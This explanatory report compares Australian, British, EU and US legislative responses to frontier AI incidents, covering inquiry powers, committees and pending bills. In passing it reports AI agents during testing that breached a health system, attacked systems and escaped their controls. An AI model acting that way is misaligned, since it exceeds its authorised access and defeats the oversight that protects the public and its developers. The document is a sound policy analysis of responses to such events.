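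Labor then went further than it had planned a year before. It had ruled out a single AI law for the whole economy, but on 10 November it announced mandatory rules for frontier developers operating in Australia. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), developers would have to maintain security controls throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework and adapt as standards change. A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", and the existing AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

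The government has not published a bill, threshold or start date. It defines frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, and a developer could not yet tell from that definition whether the law would apply to it.

Labor also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Ordinary hacking laws require prosecutors to show that someone intended the harm, but this offence would not. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has withheld the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national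 security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot check the findings behind the recommendations.

The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, made 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a plan for evaluators to work inside a laboratory with "employee-like access". The committee also wanted "limited-use" protection, so that regulators could not penalise a company based on information it had been required to report. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. The protection would weaken a company's reason to hide an incident, though it could make a prosecution harder if the company's own report held the best evidence. The government's November announcement did not mention the protection, but the rapid review had recommended exploring something similar.

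Most frontier models are trained outside Australia, and the Medicare breach came from a model that an American company was testing. The committee suggested that developers abroad could meet the evaluation requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then depend on other countries' institutes for access and candour. The directorate would not get early access to models trained abroad, because the committee tied that access to training in Australia.

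The Coalition's position has changed since 2024. In the earlier Senate inquiry, McGrath and Reynolds wrote in *Dissenting report from Senator the Hon James McGrath* that they wanted safeguards for security and democracy that did not infringe on AI's opportunities. The Australian Government noted in its reply that the Coalition had offered no alternative recommendations. Two years later Duniam, a Coalition senator, signed a request for compulsory audits. This commits him more firmly than his party, which has yet to vote on a bill.

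In 2024 the Australian Greens were disappointed that the Senate inquiry had not proposed an overarching strategy to bring Australia into line with Europe and California. The 2026 dissent also came from outside the major parties. The firm Piper Alderman names its author only as Senator Pocock, who could be either the independent David Pocock or the Green Barbara Pocock. According to the firm, the senator would make AI companies ask permission before they train on Australian work, and would leave copyright law unchanged for three years. The committee's majority insisted on payment but did not expressly require permission.

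The report's sharpest disagreement was therefore about artists' income, not about whether to audit frontier models. Australia has no frontier developer to protect, so its politicians can impose safety duties whose costs fall largely on foreign firms. But they risk losing investment and annoying the US government, which has already objected to Australia's social media laws. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, told TimesLIVE that ministers either expected no backlash or had decided that voters' worries mattered more. In a JWS Research survey in August, before news of the breach, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity.

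### The United Kingdom

British parties have changed their positions on AI law as they moved between government and opposition. In 2023, a Conservative government decided to leave AI to existing regulators. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the Labour government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed his own bill to create an AI authority. The Liberal Democrats promised a regulatory framework across all sectors in their 2024 manifesto.

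By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties had backed a statement organised by the campaign group ControlAI. The statement warned that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Its supporters included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister.

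The Commons and the Lords have about 1,400 members between them, so fewer than one in ten had signed. The total doesn't show how evenly the signatories were spread across the parties. Peers also risk less by signing than MPs do, because they never face re-election and rarely decide whether a government bill survives.

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee has six members from each House, drawn from different parties. Its remit is human rights, which AI can threaten through surveillance or biased decisions as well as through a catastrophe. Its recommendations therefore overlap only partly with proposals for frontier models, and a bill that met them could still do little about the risk of losing control of AI.

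A British select committee examines a subject or department and does not pass bills. It usually publishes its terms of reference and asks for written evidence, then questions witnesses, mostly in public. Parliament publishes the transcripts. The chair drafts a report, which the members discuss and amend in private. If they disagree, they vote, and the published minutes show how each member voted. Members of different parties usually try to agree on one text, because a divided report is easier for ministers to dismiss.

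Convention, not statute, requires the government to reply. Its guidance commits departments to answer within two months, so the human rights committee could expect a reply by about 14 November. Ministers have to answer each recommendation in public, but can reject all of them.

Most witnesses appear before House of Commons committees by invitation. A committee can also issue a formal summons, but only the full House can punish a refusal, and it has not fined anyone since 1666. These powers do not extend to people outside the country. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly refused to testify to a Commons committee about Facebook and suffered no penalty. That November the same committee learned that the head of an American software company was in London with internal Facebook documents. It sent an official to his hotel to demand them, and he handed them over. A British committee could do the same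 to a visiting AI executive, but only if it knew that the person was coming and had the right files.

### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the main American testing bills. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

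Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to act against a developer in several ways:

- It can demand documents and other information, including the results of safety tests.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through a software interface or to the source code.
- It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market.
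- It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withholding information or giving false answers is enough for a fine.

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

If the OpenAI agent had opened a health portal in Belgium, the Commission could have asked OpenAI for records without first persuading a parliament to hold an inquiry. But the Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, so OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not cover an unreleased model. A leak of non-sensitive statistics also might not have counted as a "serious incident", a term the Act reserves for events such as deaths, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission has strong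 powers, but the Act is weakest on internal tests, which is where the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened.

Party politics matters more when the EU writes or changes the law. The European Parliament, whose members sit in political groups instead of national delegations, passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. A majority that large needed votes from the centre-right, the Social Democrats and the liberals.

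The changes that took effect on 27 July 2026 are a poorer guide to the groups' views on advanced AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they postponed duties for high-risk uses of AI, including hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right and Michael McNamara of the liberals led Parliament's work on it. The package combined a delay that businesses wanted with a ban that had broad appeal, so a group could have supported it for either reason, and neither had much to do with losing control of a frontier model.

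The European Parliament has little power over reluctant witnesses. After Amazon failed to attend hearings on working conditions in its warehouses, Parliament withdrew the access passes of the company's lobbyists in February 2024. It could not fine the company or order its managers to testify.

### Powers of inquiry compared

Australia's Parliament can punish contempt with up to six months in prison, but it can fine a company at most A$25,000, a negligible sum for a frontier developer. It also cannot make ministers act. The Senate asks the government to reply to its committees within three months, and the House asks for a reply within six, but the government answered the 2024 Senate inquiry only in April 2026, according to Webb and colleagues. The table's final column lists what must follow from an inquiry, by law or by convention.

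| Body | Who sits on it | How it can compel evidence | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of the US Congress | Members of both parties, with a chair from the majority | Subpoena, which the full chamber or a court enforces | Nothing |
| Australian joint select committee | Members of both houses; in 2026, Labor, the Coalition and the crossbench | Summons within Australia; a house can fine or imprison for contempt | A government reply, often late |
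| British select or joint committee | Members of several parties from one or both Houses | Summons within the United Kingdom, with almost no modern use of penalties | A government reply within two months, by convention |
| European Commission | Officials and the experts they appoint | Formal demands and access to models, with fines of up to 3% of turnover | No fixed outcome; the Commission can order changes, restrict a model or fine its developer |

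## How investigations feed into legislation

Congress has no duty to legislate on what its committees find, so an inquiry affects the law only if members make use of it. They can do so in several ways:

- An inquiry can establish facts that members cite in support of a bill, or that a court relies on when somebody challenges the law.
- It can supply definitions and clauses, when drafters write a rule against a particular failure that the inquiry uncovered.
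- It can build a coalition among members who heard the same evidence.
- It can move a waiting bill up the agenda.
- It can lead a company to change its conduct before any statute requires it.

An investigation's effect on legislation is easiest to check in a bill's clauses, since anyone can compare the bill's text and date with the evidence. But a clause that matches a finding may have come from somewhere else, such as an earlier draft or a lawsuit.

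### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, under the Oregon Democrat Peter DeFazio, investigated for 18 months. It held five hearings, collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and interviewed about two dozen employees of Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

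The committee's Democratic staff published their final report in September 2020. Within two weeks, DeFazio and the committee's senior Republican, Sam Graves of Missouri, introduced a reform bill, which the House passed by voice vote in November. A version agreed with the Senate became law on 27 December 2020 as part of a large spending bill, under the title Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of the Act's provisions address findings in the report.

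| Finding | Clause |
|---|---|
| Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA failed to pass on safety problems | The FAA must approve the people who do this work, and companies may not interfere with it |
| Boeing withheld crucial information about MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA |
| Boeing made false assumptions about how pilots would respond | Safety assessments must use realistic assumptions about response times |
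| Managers dismissed employees' warnings | Whistleblower protection covers manufacturers' employees |

The House inquiry was one of several possible sources for these clauses. American accident investigators and an international panel of regulators had already criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots in 2019. Graves and other Republicans supported the bill but thought Congress should follow the experts' recommendations rather than the Democrats' report. The committee's most distinctive contribution was evidence from Boeing's own files. In a 2012 simulator test, for example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and the company did not tell the FAA.

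Fixing the most direct cause of the crashes didn't require a new law. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, and the FAA let the aircraft fly again more than five weeks before the act passed.

Congress passed the law 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash. At that pace, a law on the Hugging Face incident would come in late April 2028, so the lack of one in December 2026 proves little. The first House hearing on the 737 MAX came 66 days after the second crash, and Hawley's hearing on rogue AI came 81 days after OpenAI's agents began their attack.

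But DeFazio had advantages that Hawley lacks. DeFazio's committee could obtain records from a regulator as well as from the company. No agency licenses frontier models, so none has comparable files on OpenAI. DeFazio's committee also had authority over the law that needed changing. Hawley's inquiry belongs to a subcommittee of Homeland Security, but his testing bill is before the Commerce Committee, which would have to take up his findings. The crashes had also killed hundreds of people, which made it very hard to argue that Congress should do nothing.

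### The chatbot hearing of September 2025

An earlier AI hearing led to a bill much faster. On 16 September 2025, Hawley chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on how chatbots can harm minors. The witnesses included Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, whose teenage sons had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots from Character.AI and OpenAI. Garcia testified that a chatbot had drawn her son into sexual role play and presented itself as a licensed psychotherapist.

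Six weeks later Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act with cosponsors from both parties. It would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify users' ages, and make it a crime to offer minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct or encourages suicide. Chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human and could not pose as therapists or other licensed professionals.

The rule on therapists closely matches Garcia's testimony, but she had made the same allegation in a 2024 lawsuit, so the drafters could have found it there. The hearing probably did more to speed up the bill than to shape its wording. The sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, had been working together on AI since 2023, before the hearing.

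On the day of the hearing, OpenAI announced plans to estimate users' ages. The day after the bill was introduced, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Both companies were also facing lawsuits and an FTC inquiry into chatbots that had begun on 11 September, so the changes cannot be attributed to the hearing alone. The case is also weak evidence that hearings produce laws, because introducing a bill is far easier than passing one.

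### Bills and inquiries after July 2026

The table sets the main proposals that cite the July incident, or deal with what the agents did, against the progress of the inquiries.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | State of the inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act and Frontier Act introduced | No congressional letter yet |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce a ban on superintelligence | OpenAI had answered Casar's first letter three days before |
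| 9–10 September | Stop Rogue AI Act announced | Outside review published; Hawley's inquiry just opening |
| 15 September | Hawley and Blumenthal ask for a vote on their 2025 testing bill | Hawley awaiting OpenAI's answers |
| 1 October | AI Agent Accountability Act announced | One day after Hawley's hearing |
| 7 October | CLAIM Act released in draft | One week after the hearing |
| 19 November | Trahan outlines changes to the Frontier Act | No committee report |

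The AI Kill Switch Act preceded the first congressional letter to OpenAI by eight days, so the incident may have prompted the bill, but no investigation could have. The Frontier Act had even earlier roots in June's Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

By September members had better evidence, but it came mostly from outside Congress. The ten House members who wrote to their leaders on 15 September took their facts from the review by METR and Redwood Research, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. Hawley and Blumenthal likewise cited the incidents rather than an inquiry when they pressed for a vote on their 2025 bill. They wrote in the letter Solender obtained that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

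The political scientist John Kingdon described in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) how advocates keep solutions ready and attach them to a problem when it suddenly gets attention. An inquiry can help a bill prepared in advance by keeping attention on the problem, even if the inquiry adds nothing to the bill's text.

Hawley led both the inquiry and the AI Agent Accountability Act, so the Act looks like the best candidate for a bill that grew out of an inquiry. But the one day between the testimony and the bill was too short to draft it from what witnesses said. The bill also relies on tests of recklessness and reasonable safeguards, whereas Paul Ohm had urged strict liability in his testimony. Hawley's staff may have drawn on their earlier research into the incident, but no published document links a clause to that research.

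Two of Trahan's November changes fit the evidence better. One would have the Commerce Department eventually assign assessors to companies. This would address Casar's complaint to OpenAI in September that it had given "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access", as Mother Jones quotes him. The other would add disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement, a danger that Daniel Kokotajlo described at the hearing. But both ideas were already in circulation. Critics have long worried about auditors chosen by their clients, and on 9 September OpenAI itself raised the prospect of AI speeding up its own development, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

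No published clause can be confidently traced to testimony or documents that Congress obtained about the July incident. That could change if a committee receives OpenAI's internal messages, which could help drafters decide which early signs a company must report.

The inquiries may have influenced OpenAI more than any bill has. In its reply to Casar, the company described automated shutdown tools that resemble what the AI Kill Switch Act would require. It also called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, the date of Hawley's letter. But the company had its own reasons to build better controls after the breach, and Coxon's warning on 8 September had put pressure on the whole industry.

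### Research on hearings and laws

Political scientists have found that investigations can affect policy, but not that hearings reliably lead to laws. In *Investigating the President* (2016), Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler examined more than a century of congressional investigations of the executive branch. They argue that investigations can prompt legislation and can also win concessions from presidents who want to avoid a damaging fight. They studied presidents rather than companies, but these concessions resemble what Character.AI and OpenAI did in 2025.

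Hearings may matter more when witnesses discuss remedies. Paul Burstein and Elizabeth Hirsh (2007) analysed testimony on a sample of policy proposals and found that information about whether a proposal would work could affect its chances of enactment. A committee that establishes only how the agents escaped would therefore omit what undecided members may most want to know. In *Congressional Dysfunction* (2016), Jonathan Lewallen, Sean Theriault and Bryan Jones found that committee hearings had come to focus less on possible solutions and more on problems.

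Divided government does not necessarily prevent investigations or laws. David Mayhew found in *Divided We Govern* (1991) that between 1946 and 1990, major laws and highly publicised investigations were about as common when the parties split control of Congress and the presidency as when one party held both. Kriner and Liam Schwartz (2008) found instead that investigations were more common under divided government, particularly when the majority party was united. Their result suggests that the next Congress will investigate a great deal, but not that it will pass more laws.

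Committees often hold hearings on subjects they already plan to legislate on, so in all this research it is difficult to tell whether a hearing contributed to the law that followed it.

### Do inquiries replace legislation?

Mother Jones saw Hawley's inquiry as a concession rather than a path to meaningful regulation. It pointed out that most AI bills had not even received a committee vote because so many members oppose strict rules for the industry. On this view, an inquiry lets a politician look active while companies continue to police themselves.

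The Senate's recent history supports the complaint. Schumer's working group spent months consulting technology leaders before it published a roadmap in May 2024 with no specific legislation, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Schumer then urged committee chairs to produce the bills, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. Hindustan Times notes that past working groups and new committees produced only basic proposals and road maps. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said in November.

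Hearings are also attractive because they commit a party to little. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that, after Coxon's resignation, an AI program built by a member of Hakeem Jeffries's staff produced a memo recommending "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". Jeffries's office said it had not known about the program and had never used its material. The memo is therefore no evidence of his intentions, though a human adviser could easily have given the same advice.

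Defenders of inquiries reply that a good law needs a record of evidence. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, relying partly on evidence that Congress had gathered over three years of hearings. AI companies might challenge a duty to publish safety reports as compelled speech, and a similar record would help the government defend the requirement. In the Boeing inquiry, the committee found company records that gave reformers a much stronger case.

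The reply holds only if an inquiry obtains evidence that legislators lack. Hawley's inquiry has not visibly done that, but he has kept sponsoring bills while it runs, so he at least is not using it as a substitute for legislation. The objection does not quite fit House Republican leaders either, because they neither passed a safety bill nor opened a major inquiry of their own. While Congress was still investigating, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products on 9 September, according to The Straits Times.

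In the next Congress, hearings may sometimes be all that Democrats can achieve. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* points out that they could still investigate companies if their bills stall or Trump vetoes them. An inquiry would then be a fallback rather than a way to avoid legislating. One way to tell the difference is to check whether a committee's leaders turn its findings into a bill and seek a vote on it, even if they expect to lose.

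### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began on 19 November, aims to help Congress respond faster to AI incidents. Its co-chairs are Nathaniel Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer. When a serious incident occurs, they plan to convene AI developers, technical experts and officials to brief members and staff and identify possible policy responses, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026). Lau and colleagues add that members would use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to assess what went wrong.

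After the July breach, a caucus might have arranged a briefing within days. But a caucus is an informal association that can't approve bills or issue subpoenas, so a company could decline its invitation. A private briefing would also leave no public record to support a later law, and members who depend on friendly contacts at a company may hesitate to ask hostile questions.

Seven of the AI safety caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, finds notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Counting Moran, eight Republicans have joined, compared with three who signed the September letter. Joining a caucus commits a member to little, but it gives bill sponsors a list of people to approach.

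The caucus's members disagree about remedies. Whitesides rejects a choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether. But Casar, Khanna and Ansari, who are founding members alongside Obernolte and Trahan, want to ban superintelligence. The caucus plans to endorse existing bills with support from both parties, which would exclude the Sanders-Casar ban unless it gained a Republican sponsor.

### The dispute over a select committee

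A chamber creates a select committee for a particular subject and can give it powers that a caucus lacks. Solender reports that Ted Lieu has privately proposed one on AI to House Democratic leaders. In the Senate, the Democrats Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján both asked for one in September. Luján argued that task forces and caucuses cannot provide sustained oversight, and that a new committee would "complement, not displace" the existing ones (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

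Hickenlooper revived the idea in November, when Schumer and Chris Van Hollen were competing to lead the Senate Democrats. He withheld his endorsement and asked both for a plan to regulate AI from the first day, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Van Hollen backed a joint committee, with members from both chambers, but lost the vote on 1 December. Schumer has not taken a position. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a joint body to address the danger of automated AI research.

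The chairs of existing committees have the most to lose from a select committee. Semafor reported that some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against one. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, wants to see the specifics. Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labour committee, has not endorsed the idea.

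Their resistance is partly about influence, but they also have a practical argument. Standing committees already have staff and the authority to approve bills, while a new committee would need time to hire experts. If it could only recommend laws, it would add a step to an already slow process.

A committee can help produce a law even if it has no authority to approve legislation. The House committee on competition with China lacked that authority, but its leaders from both parties introduced a bill in March 2024 to force the sale or ban of TikTok. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 two days later, and it became law in April. An AI committee could work the same way if the chairs of the standing committees cooperated.

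Seats on the new committee might secure that cooperation. When Jeffries created a Democratic commission on AI in December 2025, he made Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees, ex officio co-chairs (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025). Lofgren is now poised to chair the Science Committee and calls AI one of her priorities (FedScoop, *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*).

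House Democrats could create a select committee without Republican votes in the rules package the House adopts in January. In the Senate, opponents could filibuster a resolution to create one, and a joint committee would need the agreement of both chambers. After the House adopts its rules, each of its standing committees must submit an oversight plan, according to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). The OpenAI inquiry will have to compete for a place in those plans with many other promised investigations. Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026) lists, among others, investigations of Nvidia's chip sales and the technology companies that supply the Department of Homeland Security.
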